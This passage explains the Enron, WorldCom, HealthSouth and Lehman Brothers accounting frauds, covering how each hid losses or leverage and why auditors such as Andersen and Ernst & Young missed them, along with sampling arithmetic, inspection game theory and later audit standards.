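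Now suppose that Enron sets up a special purpose entity to take the bank's place. Enron gives it 1.5 million Enron shares, which trade at $80 and so are worth 120 million. An outsider adds 4 million in cash, a little over 3% of the total, and soon gets it back as a "return". The start-up falls to 20 million as before, and the entity owes Enron 80 million. Two things can happen:

- **Enron's shares stay at $80.** The entity has 120 million and can pay. Enron reports a loss of 80 million on the start-up and a gain of 80 million on the hedge, so its profit looks untouched. Its shareholders are still 80 million worse off, because the entity is paying Enron with shares that Enron gave it.
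- **Enron's shares fall to $30.** The entity has only 45 million and is 35 million short. Enron has to report that loss just when investors are already selling its shares, and the news may push the price down and increase the shortfall.

Enron first tried this in June 1999 with its stake in Rhythms NetConnections, an internet company. The outside money came from LJM1, a partnership managed by Fastow. Enron's board had allowed him to manage it, and later a larger partnership, LJM2, even though he would be dealing with his own employer. The new entity promised Enron protection worth about $104 million but had about $84 million in assets, nearly all of it Enron stock. Vincent Kaminski, who ran Enron's research group, later calculated a 68% chance that the entity would be unable to pay.

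Enron repeated the idea on a larger scale in 2000 with the four Raptors. The first, Talon, received Enron shares and rights to shares with a market value of $537 million. Talon could not sell them for three years, so the parties valued them about 35% lower, and Talon owed Enron only the lower amount. Enron counted the $187 million difference, plus $30 million in cash from LJM2, as $217 million that Talon could afford to lose.

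LJM2's money was hardly at risk. Under an unwritten understanding, Talon would not hedge anything until LJM2 had received at least $41 million. Enron provided the money by buying an option from Talon that would pay off only if Enron's share price fell sharply, and Talon passed the money to LJM2. LJM2 then had its investment back with a profit, though on paper its original $30 million was still in Talon.

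After that, nobody on Talon's side had much reason to resist a bad deal. Fastow signed Talon's contracts, and Enron's chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, signed for Enron. Many of the contracts were dated 3 August 2000, although the two sides did not finalize them until mid-September. Shares in Avici Systems, one of the companies covered, fell from a record $162.50 on 3 August to $95.50 by mid-September. The earlier date let Enron offset nearly $75 million of losses that had already happened, although Powers and his colleagues found no direct evidence of why anyone chose it.

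The third Raptor was even more fragile. It held stock in New Power, an energy supplier that Enron had created, and insured Enron against a fall in that stock. When New Power's price dropped from $27 to below $10 within weeks, the Raptor owed Enron more while its own assets lost value.

By the end of 2000, two of the Raptors could not cover their obligations. Enron had the stronger two guarantee the weaker two for 45 days, a period that ran past the year-end. In March 2001 it added contracts for millions more Enron shares, which allowed it to report a loss of $36.6 million instead of $504 million. Management did not tell the board about either step. The table gives Enron's pre-tax earnings in millions of dollars, as reconstructed by Powers and his colleagues.

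| Quarter | As Enron reported them | Without the Raptors |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2000 | 364 | 295 |
| October to December 2000 | 286 | −176 |
| January to March 2001 | 536 | 281 |
| April to June 2001 | 530 | 490 |
| July to September 2001 | −210 | −461 |
| Total | 1,506 | 429 |

The figure for the last quarter excludes the $710 million that Enron lost by closing the Raptors in September 2001. On 16 October Enron announced the loss, which was $544 million after tax, and said that shareholders' equity would fall by $1.2 billion. About $1 billion of that fall corrected an elementary error. The Raptors had given Enron promissory notes in exchange for Enron shares, and Enron had counted the notes as an increase in its equity. Enron's bankruptcy advisers later told Batson that the company was insolvent under the legal tests for fraudulent transfers by the end of 1999, a year for which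 it had reported a profit of $893 million.

### What Arthur Andersen knew

Andersen advised Enron on these deals and then audited the results. According to Enron's records, Andersen billed $5.7 million between 1997 and 2001 for work on the Chewco and LJM transactions, on top of its regular audit fees. It billed about $1.3 million for the Raptors. Enron's 2001 proxy statement, a document sent to shareholders before a vote, listed Andersen's total fees as $25 million for the 2000 audit and $27 million for other services.

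Some people inside Andersen had doubts. Its Houston team recorded in December 2000 that it had consulted two partners in Chicago about the Raptors' 45-day guarantee, and it let Enron go ahead. According to an amended memo dated 12 October 2001, the Chicago partners had advised that the guarantee was not a permissible way to avoid reporting the loss. The amended memo is more damaging to the Houston team, but it dates from ten months later, when Andersen had already hired lawyers. Carl Bass, a member of the group that set the firm's accounting policy, had also objected to parts of Enron's accounting. Andersen took him off Enron matters in March 2001, after Enron complained about him.

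An internal email from February 2001 suggests that Andersen was worried about how Enron described its deals with Fastow's partnerships. A week later, however, the partner in charge told the directors' audit committee that Andersen had reviewed the disclosure and would issue an unqualified opinion. The directors did have other warnings. According to a 2002 U.S. Senate report on their conduct, Andersen briefed them on high-risk areas of the accounts.

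Powers and his colleagues concluded that Andersen had failed in its duties. Andersen replied that they were trying to protect Enron's leaders and directors by blaming others (CNN, 2002). The complaint had some basis, since one of those colleagues, Herbert Winokur, had chaired the board's finance committee when it approved the first Raptor. But he took no part in the findings about the board, which were harsh. Batson, who had no such connection, thought a court could find that Andersen had been negligent and had helped Enron's officers to breach their duties. He added that Andersen could argue in its defence that Enron's own officers had taken part in the wrongdoing.

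*Rush to judgment* (Morrison, 2004) is the fullest published defence of Andersen. Morrison is a retired accountant who began her career at the firm, and her husband had been a partner there. She points out that Andersen did not audit Chewco or the LJM partnerships, and so had no right to see their records. Thomas Bauer, an Andersen partner, testified that he had asked for the documents on Chewco's formation, and that Enron's Ben Glisan told him Enron did not have them and could not get them. Andersen's chief executive testified that the firm had not known about the cash in the reserve accounts. Morrison also stresses that once Andersen learned the truth, it alerted the authorities, withdrew its opinion and made Enron correct the accounts.

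Her argument is strongest on Chewco, where the auditors may well have been deceived. But they knew that most of the supposed outside capital had come from a large financial institution, and an Enron officer had signed the letter that provided for the deposit. They might have exposed the problem by asking Barclays directly what security it held. Her argument is much weaker on the Raptors, because Andersen's accountants helped to design them and knew that Enron's own shares backed the hedges.

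Andersen's destruction of documents contributed more to the firm's collapse than its accounting did. *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005), available on Justia, gives the Supreme Court's account. On 9 October 2001 an Andersen lawyer, Nancy Temple, noted that an SEC investigation was "highly probable". The next day a partner urged staff to follow the firm's policy on discarding files, and said it would be "great" if they destroyed something under the policy and a lawsuit arrived the day after. On 23 October, when Andersen already had a copy of the SEC's letter to Enron, the head of the Enron team, David Duncan, told his colleagues to comply with the policy, and large-scale shredding followed. The shredding stopped on 9 November, the day after a subpoena arrived.

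Morrison says that staff destroyed duplicates, old magazines and requests for charitable donations. That may be true of much of the paper, but nobody can now check all of it. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002 after ten days of deliberation. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the verdict in 2005, because the trial judge had told jurors that they could convict even if Andersen honestly believed it was acting lawfully, and that they did not have to connect the shredding to any particular proceeding that Andersen foresaw. The Court ruled on those instructions and did not decide whether Andersen had meant to obstruct anyone. By then the firm had long stopped auditing public companies.

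### What outsiders could see

Enron mentioned the LJM partnerships in its filings from 1999 onwards, though journalists later called them "secret". The 2000 proxy statement named Fastow as their manager. The 2000 annual report described the Raptors' funding at some length and disclosed that hedges with them had brought in about $500 million of revenue, which offset falls in the value of Enron's investments. A reader could have compared that figure with Enron's reported net income of $979 million for the year and asked who was paying Enron for the losses it had hedged.

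The filings would not have given a clear answer. From mid-2000, Enron's footnotes identified the partnerships only as "the Related Party" and Fastow only as a senior officer. Enron disclosed in one footnote that it had paid $123 million for options on its own shares, but not that the options would pay off if the shares fell. It also told investors that the terms of these deals were comparable to those it could have got from unrelated parties, but Powers and his colleagues found no sign that anyone had checked. Even after months with access to company records, they could not match some footnotes to actual transactions.

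Enron's filings left out other facts altogether. In the second half of 1999 Enron sold seven assets to Fastow's partnerships, and it later bought five of them back. It reported the sales but did not say that some later purchases were buybacks. It did not disclose that LJM2 had received $82 million from two Raptors before they began hedging, or that Fastow had made at least $30 million from the partnerships. The filings also omitted Chewco's reserve accounts.

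A few outsiders became suspicious anyway. In September 2000 Jonathan Weil, a reporter at the *Wall Street Journal*, showed that much of the profit at energy traders consisted of mark-to-market gains that had not yet produced cash. Without them, Enron would have reported a loss for the second quarter of 2000. His article caught the attention of Jim Chanos, a short seller (an investor who profits when a share falls). Chanos worked out that Enron was earning about 7% before tax on its capital, while the capital probably cost it closer to 9%. He also read the footnotes about the partnerships repeatedly and could not tell how they affected Enron's finances. He began betting against the shares that November. In March 2001 Bethany McLean asked in *Fortune* how exactly Enron made its money.

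Professional analysts had the same documents. The Columbia law professor John Coffee told Multinational Monitor that only one of the twenty or so analysts who followed Enron advised clients to sell before the bankruptcy, and only at the last minute. The SEC had the documents too, but Kroger says it did not even review Enron's quarterly reports.

### Gatekeepers, complexity or inattention

In *Understanding Enron*, Coffee blames the gatekeepers, meaning the auditors, analysts and lawyers who stake their reputations on a company's claims. In his view, going along with a client became more profitable and less risky during the 1990s. Audit firms were selling more and more consulting to the companies they audited. A 1994 Supreme Court decision stopped investors from suing firms that had merely aided a fraud, and a 1995 law made auditors harder to sue and usually limited their liability to their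 own share of the damage.

Suppose an auditor can keep a client worth 5 million in future profit by approving doubtful accounts, but doing so carries a 10% risk of a lawsuit that would cost 80 million. The expected cost is 8 million, more than the client is worth, so the auditor does better financially by refusing. If consulting raises the client's worth to 15 million and the new laws halve the cost of losing a lawsuit, the expected cost falls to 4 million and the auditor does better by approving the accounts.

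Enron's fees only partly fit this argument. Coffee says that a traditional auditor would have been irrational to risk its reputation for a client that brought in less than 1% of its revenue. Enron's $52 million in fees was about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of roughly $9 billion, so the firm as a whole should still have refused to take that risk. But Enron was the most important client for Duncan and the Houston office. When Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron in February 2001, they thought its fees might reach $100 million a year. Morrison objects that they picked the figure arbitrarily and were more concerned about the kind of work involved. Even so, the partners with the most to lose from upsetting Enron decided on its accounts.

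Coffee calls Enron too unusual to prove a general failure, and relies partly on a wider trend. The number of American companies correcting past accounts rose from 158 in 1998 to 233 in 2000. Weaker auditing could explain the increase, but so could regulators becoming stricter about old errors. Congress largely accepted the gatekeeper argument and restricted auditors' consulting in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

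Schwarcz is more pessimistic. He thinks some deals are so complex that a company can describe them only by oversimplifying or by giving details that most investors can't follow. Investors then have to trust management's judgement, which is dangerous when managers profit personally from the deals. He also defends some of Enron's accounting choices as close calls that look worse in hindsight. He is clearly right that it was a close call whether Fastow controlled the LJM partnerships for accounting purposes. Powers and his colleagues spent a long time on that question and decided that the rules gave no clear answer.

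But the main problem with the Raptors was not hard to explain. When Enron's finance committee considered the first one in May 2000, the corporate secretary wrote in her notes, "Does not transfer economic risk but transfers P&L [profit and loss] volatility". Enron could have told shareholders that it was insuring its investments through entities whose main asset was its own stock, and that their outside backer had already got its money back. Most investors would have understood that. The complexity made it harder to work this out from the footnotes, and Schwarcz accepts that Enron may have kept its disclosure thin on purpose. His argument better suits deals whose risks depend on the details.

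The journalist Malcolm Gladwell argued in a 2007 *New Yorker* essay, "Open Secrets", that Enron had disclosed most of what mattered and that few people had worked to understand it. He borrowed a distinction from the security analyst Gregory Treverton between a puzzle, which someone can solve by finding a missing fact, and a mystery, which calls for better judgement about facts already available. He considered Enron a mystery. Besides Weil's article, he cited a group of Cornell business students who studied the company's published accounts in 1998, warned that it might be manipulating its earnings, and recommended selling the shares.

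The share price gives him some support. Enron's shares fell from about $84 at the start of 2001 to $27 by the end of September, before the company announced its losses on the Raptors. They had therefore lost about two-thirds of their value while investors knew little about the hidden terms. Falling technology shares and the sudden resignation of the chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, in August explain part of the fall, but anyone who looked could also see that Enron depended on mark-to-market gains.

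Chewco fits Gladwell's account badly. It was a puzzle in his sense, and the missing fact was a $6.6 million deposit. Careful reading would not have revealed the deposit, or the hundreds of millions in debt that Enron had to add to its accounts as a result. Nor would it have revealed Fastow's earnings or the buybacks.

Chanos didn't need any of those facts to bet against the company, and he didn't know how the partnerships worked. His comparison of 7% with 9% showed that the business was probably losing money for its investors, whatever the footnotes meant, though it could not have shown that Enron was breaking any rules. The analysts could have made the same comparison, but they had different incentives. Chanos would make money only if the shares fell, while the analysts' pay, as Coffee points out, came largely from investment banking, which depended on staying friendly with companies like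 Enron.

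## WorldCom and HealthSouth: false entries placed where auditors did not look

WorldCom's accountants mostly entered false numbers in the ledger, whereas Enron's had used partnerships, options and guarantees to report losses as profits. WorldCom, a telephone company based in Mississippi, had grown in the 1990s by buying other companies with its own shares, so it needed its share price to keep rising. When the industry slumped in 2000, WorldCom's chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, kept promising double-digit growth, and the chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, had his staff alter the accounts to match.

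WorldCom went bankrupt in July 2002. In their *Report of Investigation*, three directors who joined the board that month (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003) counted more than $9 billion of false or unsupported entries between 1999 and early 2002. They could not interview Bernard Ebbers, the former chief executive, Scott Sullivan, the former chief financial officer, or anyone from the auditor, Arthur Andersen, and they saw only some of Andersen's papers. Sullivan later pleaded guilty to fraud, and a jury convicted Ebbers in 2005.

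### Running costs recorded as investments

WorldCom's largest expense was its line costs, largely the fees it paid other companies to carry its calls. Such fees buy nothing lasting, so a company must deduct them from profit in full right away. When it buys something that lasts for years, such as a cable, it records the purchase as an asset and spreads the cost over the asset's life. Suppose a company has 80 million left after its other expenses and then pays 100 million in line costs. It has lost 20 million. If it instead records the 100 million as equipment that will last ten years, it deducts only 10 million this year and reports a profit of 70 million, though it has paid out the same cash.

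WorldCom's staff first cut reported line costs by drawing down accruals, the amounts a company sets aside for bills it expects. These entries totaled about $3.3 billion in 1999 and 2000. Drawing down accruals is proper when a company has set aside too much, but WorldCom often did it without any analysis. By the end of 2000 there was little left to draw down, so Sullivan had staff move $3.5 billion of line costs into asset accounts over the next five quarters. In the second quarter of 2001, moving $560 million turned a pre-tax loss of $401 million into a profit of $159 million. The entries also kept reported line costs at about 42% of revenue, a figure WorldCom stressed to investors, when the true share was usually above 50%.

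### What Andersen tested

The entries were enormous. On 17 July 2001, an accountant made one for exactly $560,000,000 with no supporting documents. Andersen missed them largely because of how it chose what to examine. To test capital spending, it picked a handful of construction projects and checked an invoice or similar document for each. The false assets belonged to no project, so the sample could not include them. Andersen could have started from the ledger total and checked which projects accounted for it, but it apparently never did.

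WorldCom's accountants also knew in advance what the auditors would test. In August 2001 they received Andersen's plan, which covered the accounts for unfinished construction. Those accounts held $544 million of line costs. "You know what my only concern is," one of the accountants wrote to the controller, David Myers. Within a week a manager had moved the costs into accounts for equipment already in use, as ten assets of exactly $54.4 million each. The next quarter's $560 million followed in September, and Andersen did its testing in October and November. Beresford and his colleagues thought the timing clearly suggested an attempt to avoid the auditors. The manager may have had a second motive, having also worried that WorldCom was not depreciating the growing balance.

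Andersen also compared each quarter's figures with earlier ones, partly by computer, and was reassured when little had changed. But Sullivan's staff had chosen the false entries to keep the figures steady. Because the whole industry was in trouble, a cost ratio that stayed at 42% should have worried the auditors more than a changing one.

Andersen asked several times for access to the computerised general ledger, which would have shown the entries plainly, but WorldCom's managers refused. Andersen also asked every quarter for a list of significant entries made at headquarters after the quarter ended, but its working papers contain no such lists. Andersen could have complained to the board's audit committee or declined to give an opinion, but it apparently did neither.

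Andersen rated WorldCom a "maximum risk" client, and at a meeting in June 2001 its staff named improper capitalisation as a way managers might cheat. They judged this unlikely and did not change their audit plan. Under the audit risk model, a high-risk client requires extra testing, which Andersen did not do. WorldCom did deceive Andersen in other ways, for instance by giving it a doctored revenue report in which staff had moved $211 million of suspicious items into regional sales totals, but Andersen knew that it had not seen the ledger.

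### How WorldCom's internal auditors found the entries

Cynthia Cooper ran WorldCom's internal audit department, which examined the company's operations and controls. It reported mainly to Sullivan and until 2002 generally left financial reporting to Andersen. Her staff came close to finding the fraud in late 2001, when they received a chart showing $2.3 billion of capital spending under the heading "Corporate", compared with $2.9 billion for the group that ran WorldCom's entire network. One of Cooper's managers, Glyn Smith, asked what the corporate projects were. The final version of the chart showed only $174 million, and a footnote listed line costs among the items left out, but nobody pursued the matter.

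In May 2002, a month after Ebbers resigned, Cooper started a follow-up audit earlier than planned. On 29 May a manager told her team that "prepaid capacity", a term they had apparently never heard, explained part of a gap between two spending reports. Sullivan told Cooper that it meant capitalised line costs, and asked her to delay the audit until the third quarter and then examine only the second quarter. He was planning a large restructuring charge that could have hidden the write-off of the false assets, but Cooper continued the audit without waiting.

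Cooper's colleague Gene Morse then gained access to the computerised journal entries and quickly found a false one because it was a large, round number. Robert Pierson, who worked in operations, had found the entries the same month after searching for about ten minutes. On 17 June Cooper and Smith went from office to office asking for the supporting documents. An accountant who had made one of the entries referred Cooper and Smith to her superiors, one of whom claimed not to know what prepaid capacity was. Myers, the controller, admitted that he had no support for the entries and said he would not create any.

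Cooper had already told Max Bobbitt, who sat on the audit committee, and KPMG, which had just replaced Andersen. KPMG rejected Sullivan's justification, the board dismissed him, and on 25 June WorldCom announced that it had wrongly moved $3.85 billion out of expenses.

Cooper's team worked inside the company, but managers could still restrict its access to the ledger. When Myers learned in July 2001 that the team was reviewing line costs, he had it locked out of the part that showed headquarters' adjustments. The team got into the system in 2002 and then insisted on seeing documents when managers offered explanations.

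### HealthSouth's small entries

HealthSouth, an Alabama company with about 1,800 clinics and surgery centres, made its false entries very small. A 14-month review for its board found $2.7 billion of fraudulent entries, according to Accounting Today's *HealthSouth Report Finds $2.7B in Fraudulent Accounting Entries*.

The SEC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief* against five members of HealthSouth's accounting staff sets out the alleged method. Each quarter, senior accountants compared the company's true earnings with Wall Street's forecasts. They called the shortfall "the hole" and the false entries that filled it "dirt". Many of these entries reduced HealthSouth's estimate of how much of its bills insurers would not pay. If a clinic bills $100 and expects insurers to pay $60, it deducts $40. Reducing the deduction to $35 adds $5 to revenue. To keep the books balanced, the accountants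 added the same amount to an asset such as equipment, inventory or cash.

The people falsifying HealthSouth's accounts knew that the auditors, Ernst & Young, questioned additions to equipment above a certain size, so they kept the false additions at each facility below that size. They also varied the false inventory figures between facilities, because identical increases might have looked suspicious. Michael Vines, who had worked in the fixed assets department, testified to Congress that the auditors ignored items under $5,000 (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *The Financial Collapse of HealthSouth*, 2004). He also agreed that more than $1 billion of expenses had been recorded as assets, which would take over 200,000 items of less than $5,000 each. HCCA, an association for health-care compliance staff, says about 1,500 false entries followed one $7.5 million shortfall in 1996, an average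 of $5,000 each.

HealthSouth's internal auditors checked the clinics but had no access to the corporate books. A forensic accountant later testified that the clinics sent in accurate results and that accountants at headquarters changed them just before the company reported (the Los Angeles Times' *Expert Describes Doctoring of Numbers at HealthSouth*).

Diana Henze, who ran the computer process that combined the clinics' figures, noticed that earnings jumped after closed-door meetings. In late 1999 she complained to the compliance department and explained how to search for the entries. Kelly Cullison of that department ran the searches and found large sums, but she was not allowed to see the supporting documents. Her supervisor told her the matter was closed, and the fraud did not come out until 2003.

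By the end of that year, the Department of Justice had obtained guilty pleas from five former chief financial officers. They blamed the chief executive, Richard Scrushy, who denied any part in the fraud. The judge at his trial dismissed more than half of the charges, and the jury acquitted him of the rest (EBSCO's *HealthSouth scandal*). In a 2009 civil case, which required less proof, an Alabama judge held him responsible and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion. Ernst & Young argued that executives had faked documents to deceive it (Accounting Today's *E&Y Files Suit Against HealthSouth*). But a congressional committee had found a memo indicating that someone had warned the firm about HealthSouth's accounting about five years before (Los Angeles Times' *Panel Cites Warnings on HealthSouth*).

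### The arithmetic of sampling

A random sample can be surprisingly effective against false entries. If a share q of a very large set of entries is false and an auditor draws n of them at random, the chance of drawing no false ones is about

(1 − q)ⁿ

If 1% of a ledger's entries are false and an auditor draws 300 at random, the chance of missing every false entry is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, even if the ledger has millions of entries.

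The formula assumes that any entry could be drawn. If the auditor looks only at entries above $5,000 and all the false ones are smaller, the chance of missing them all is 100%, whether the auditor examines 300 entries or 300,000. Similarly, an auditor at WorldCom could have checked every authorised project without finding any false assets.

Auditors have good reason to concentrate on large items, since most of the money is usually there, but they can do so and still give small items a chance of being examined. One method is to pick dollars at random and examine the item each one belongs to, which makes a $50,000 item ten times as likely to be picked as a $5,000 one. The SEC alleged that by mid-2002 about a third of HealthSouth's reported property and equipment was false. If so, ten dollars picked at random from that account would all have belonged to genuine items only 1.7% of the time, because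 (2/3)¹⁰ is about 0.017.

An auditor who samples a false entry must also recognise it as false. When Ernst & Young questioned an entry at HealthSouth, an accountant allegedly found an invoice for a similar amount from another facility, altered it and gave it to the auditors. If auditors recognise only half of the false entries they sample, the chance of missing the fraud in the first example rises from 5% to 22% (0.995³⁰⁰). This calculation assumes that auditors have an independent chance of recognising each false entry. If the same kind of forged invoice deceives them every time, a larger sample will not help them detect the fraud.

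### The inspection game

The size of a sample also affects whether anyone tries to cheat. Game theorists have studied this since the 1960s, originally to plan inspections under arms control treaties. Suppose a manager gains g from cheating if nobody finds out, suffers a penalty P if someone does, and faces a probability d of detection. Cheating does not pay if

d × P > (1 − d) × g, which is the same as d > g / (g + P)

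With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 90, the threshold is 10/100, so any chance of detection above 10% should be enough.

Suppose an auditor can visit 12 of a company's 100 warehouses each year. If the auditor picks them at random and always spots cheating, every manager faces a 12% risk of being caught and has reason to stay honest. If the managers know which 12 the auditor will visit, the managers of the other 88 can cheat safely, although the auditor does just as much work. If the auditor visits at random but recognises only half of the false stock counts, the risk falls to 6% and cheating becomes worthwhile again.

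The auditor has incentives too. If a visit costs 2 and catching a cheat is worth 50, a visit is worthwhile only when the chance of cheating is above 4%. If every manager is honest, the auditor saves money by not visiting, and then cheating becomes profitable. In the game's equilibrium, both sides act at random, with the auditor visiting 10% of the warehouses and 4% of the managers cheating. Raising the penalty from 90 to 190 lets the auditor visit half as often but leaves the cheating rate at 4%. An auditor who is required to visit more than 10% of the warehouses, however honest the managers seem, can stop the cheating altogether, which is a good argument for making some tests compulsory.

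The threshold may be much higher for managers already in trouble. Ebbers had borrowed heavily against his WorldCom shares, so a fall in the price could have ruined him. If the gain in the example is 60, the chance of detection has to exceed 40%. Someone who has already committed fraud may also face little extra punishment for another quarter of it. With a gain of 10 and an added penalty of 10, the threshold is 50%. Myers told the internal auditors that it was hard to stop once the entries had started.

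### What auditing standards now require

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants issued a stricter fraud standard, SAS 99, in October 2002, and the PCAOB's current rules keep its main requirements. *AS 2301* requires auditors to make some of their tests unpredictable from year to year. They can make surprise visits, change the timing of a test, or examine smaller items than usual. Under *AS 2315*, auditors who draw a sample should give every item in the population a chance of selection. They may still test only the large items, but they cannot then treat the results as evidence about the small ones.

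*AS 2401* requires auditors checking journal entries for signs of override to pay particular attention to those made at the end of a reporting period. Its warning signs include round numbers, entries with little or no explanation, seldom-used accounts, and entries by people who don't normally make them. Auditors must also tell the audit committee if management unreasonably restricts their work, which Andersen apparently failed to do.

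These rules address the particular failures at WorldCom and HealthSouth, but they leave a lot to the auditor's discretion. The PCAOB requires only "an element" of unpredictability, so an auditor might comply by adding one or two small surprises. Managers can also read the list of warning signs and make false entries that avoid them. WorldCom's entry for the third quarter of 2001 was for $742,725,000, which looks less suspicious than the rounder $560,000,000. Knowing about a test in advance is valuable enough that KPMG staff later obtained confidential lists of the firm's audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect.

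Auditors can now use software to search every entry in a ledger. A search for very large entries with no project attached would have exposed WorldCom's false entries in minutes. Finding HealthSouth's would have required a different search, such as comparing the equipment recorded at each clinic with payments to suppliers.

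## Lehman Brothers: borrowing reported as sales

Lehman Brothers, a New York investment bank, went bankrupt in September 2008, and the court appointed a lawyer to examine why it had failed. In *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner*, Valukas (2010) found that Lehman had been borrowing as much as $50 billion just before the end of each quarter, in a form that let it report the loans as sales. Searching the ledger for false entries would not have exposed this, because the entries recorded real deals with other banks.

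### Turning a loan into a sale

Investment banks fund much of their trading with repurchase agreements, or repos. A bank might hand over bonds worth $102 for $100 in cash and promise to buy them back a few days later for $100 plus a little interest. If the bank doesn't pay, the other side keeps the bonds. This is in effect a loan secured by the bonds, and the bank normally records it as one, keeping the bonds among its assets and listing the $100 it owes among its debts.

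In a "Repo 105", Lehman handed over at least $105 of bonds for each $100 of cash. (The version for shares was called Repo 108.) Lehman used the same contracts and mostly the same counterparties as for its ordinary repos, but it recorded the deal as a sale.

Lehman based this on SFAS 140, the American accounting standard for such transfers, under which a company has sold its bonds only if it has given up control of them. A company that promises to buy the bonds back has usually kept control. But the standard also required it to hold enough cash from the deal to pay "substantially all" of the cost of replacing the bonds if the other side failed to return them. The Financial Accounting Standards Board said that this required judgement, and that cash worth 98% of the bonds would typically be enough. In an ordinary repo, $100 of cash covers 98% of $102 of bonds, but in a Repo 105 it covers only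 95% of $105 of bonds. Lehman decided that 95% was not "substantially all", so it had given up control.

Lehman accepted worse terms to get the accounting it wanted. It provided extra bonds that its counterparties usually hadn't asked for, and it generally paid more interest than on an ordinary repo. Like Enron with its 3% of outside capital, Lehman designed the deal to meet a numerical threshold in the rules.

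SFAS 140 also required the bonds to be beyond the reach of Lehman's creditors if it went bankrupt. Lehman could not find an American law firm willing to give a legal opinion that the bonds met this requirement. The London firm Linklaters gave one under English law for Lehman's British subsidiary, so Lehman's American businesses sent their bonds to London and the subsidiary made the deals for them.

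### Two points of leverage

Suppose a bank has equity of $25 billion and net assets of $350 billion. Net assets leave out certain items, such as securities the bank holds as collateral for loans to others. The bank's net leverage is 350/25 = 14, and a fall of about 7% in those assets' value would wipe out its equity. If it borrows $50 billion through ordinary repos and uses the cash to repay other debts, its leverage is still 14 because it has only swapped one debt for another.

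With Repo 105, the bank hands over $52.5 billion of bonds for the same $50 billion. It takes the bonds off its balance sheet and adds the cash, plus a $2.5 billion asset for the right to buy back $52.5 billion of bonds for $50 billion, so total assets don't change. It then uses the cash to repay other debts, which reduces net assets to $300 billion and leverage to 300/25 = 12. A few days into the new quarter, it borrows $50 billion elsewhere and buys the bonds back, and leverage returns to 14.

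Lehman's deals usually lasted seven to ten days. Valukas gives these figures for its last three published quarters:

| End of quarter | Repo 105 and 108 ($ billion) | Reported net leverage | Net leverage without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | 38.6 | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | 49.1 | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | 50.4 | 12.1 | 13.9 |

Lehman did reduce its quarter-end leverage over these six months, by almost as much as it reported. But each published figure was nearly two points too low, at a time when investors and rating agencies were pressing investment banks to borrow less. Lehman also held a lot of property and loans that it could sell only at a large loss, and selling a few cheaply would have cast doubt on its valuations of the rest. It tried to use some of its less liquid assets in Repo 105 deals, but no one would accept them. So it mostly used Repo 105 to remove assets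 it could have sold easily, while its chief financial officer was telling analysts that leverage was falling because Lehman was selling assets that were hard to trade.

The daily totals show that Lehman used the deals to make its balance sheet look smaller at the end of the quarter. It had $24 billion of them on 15 February 2008, $40 billion on 28 February and $49 billion on the 29th, when the quarter ended. Two weeks later it had less than $13 billion. The day before the quarter ended, one manager asked a colleague for another $2 billion of reductions and added, "Cost is irrelevant, we need to do it."

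Senior finance staff had set two rules to smooth out these spikes. The total was supposed to stay at about 80% of the month-end figure throughout the month, and the month-end figure was not supposed to exceed 120% of the daily average. Lehman broke both rules at quarter-end. One of the people who set them said they were meant to ensure the deals had a legitimate business purpose. Valukas didn't believe this, because nobody could explain why a useful form of borrowing would need such limits. He thought the rules were meant to keep the deals from attracting notice.

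Suspicious readers could at least find clues in Enron's footnotes. Lehman never mentioned Repo 105 in its reports, where it told investors that it treated repurchase agreements as financings. Neither Lehman's board nor its regulators knew about the deals. Most of the directors Valukas asked said they would have wanted to know. One, the economist Henry Kaufman, disagreed, saying that only a change of four or five points in leverage would have been significant.

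### What Ernst & Young knew

Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, had known about the Repo 105 policy for years. The lead audit partner, William Schlich, told Valukas that the firm had discussed Lehman's reading of SFAS 140 and agreed with it. He called this review "theoretical". The auditors had not examined the actual deals, their volume or their purpose, and had not reviewed the Linklaters opinion.

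The auditors did have some figures. In August and November 2007 Lehman gave them a list of the methods it used to shrink its balance sheet, which showed $29 billion of Repo 105 deals at the end of February 2007. Their working papers also recorded that Lehman would consider reopening a closed balance sheet for any item that moved net leverage by 0.1, or about $1.8 billion. In February 2008 Repo 105's effect on net leverage was nineteen times that threshold. According to a later complaint by New York's attorney general, as summarised by Compliance Week, some of the audit firm's mid-level managers questioned the deals, but the discussion ended before it reached the partner in charge.

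Matthew Lee, a senior vice president responsible for Lehman's global balance sheet, gave a more direct warning. On 16 May 2008 he wrote to senior managers about several accounting problems, though not about Repo 105. Ernst & Young helped to investigate, and on 12 June Schlich and another partner, Hillary Hansen, interviewed him. According to Hansen's notes, Lee told them that Lehman had moved $50 billion off its balance sheet at the end of the quarter and brought it back days later.

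The next day Schlich met the board's audit committee, which had asked to hear about every allegation Lee made. He did not mention this one then or at two further meetings in July. Hansen had raised the $50 billion with Gerard Reilly, a Lehman finance executive, who, according to Schlich, said he knew nothing about it. The auditors did not pursue the matter further, and on 10 July they signed a clean review of the quarter's accounts. Schlich later said he didn't remember Lee talking about Repo 105, though he did not dispute the notes.

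Ernst & Young could easily have checked this, because Lehman's staff tracked the deals every day. Lehman Brothers' *Global Consolidated Balance Sheet* (2008), an internal report for 25 August, has a column for them, and Ernst & Young could have asked for the same report for 30 May.

### "In accordance with" the rules

Valukas concluded that Lehman's estate had several negligence claims against Ernst & Young that were strong enough to put before a court. New York's attorney general sued the firm in December 2010. Ernst & Young (2010) replied that nobody could have a claim against an auditor when the accounting for the underlying transaction followed GAAP. It added that the accounts clearly showed a highly leveraged company in a risky business, and that Lehman had failed during a global financial crisis.

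New York answered, as quoted by Courthouse News, that GAAP itself forbids misleading accounts, so following one standard to a misleading result does not comply with GAAP. The judges who heard the appeal of WorldCom's Bernard Ebbers against his conviction had already observed that a company can comply with particular GAAP rules and still publish misleading statements. Valukas relied on that case and saw no need to decide whether Repo 105 satisfied SFAS 140.

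Investors were also suing, and in July 2011 the federal judge Lewis Kaplan let the core of their case proceed, according to The D&O Diary's *Lehman Brothers Credit Crisis-Related Securities Suit to Proceed* (2011). Going Concern quotes him as writing that if Lee had said what the investors alleged, Ernst & Young arguably had notice that the balance sheet might not meet GAAP's overall requirement of fair presentation.

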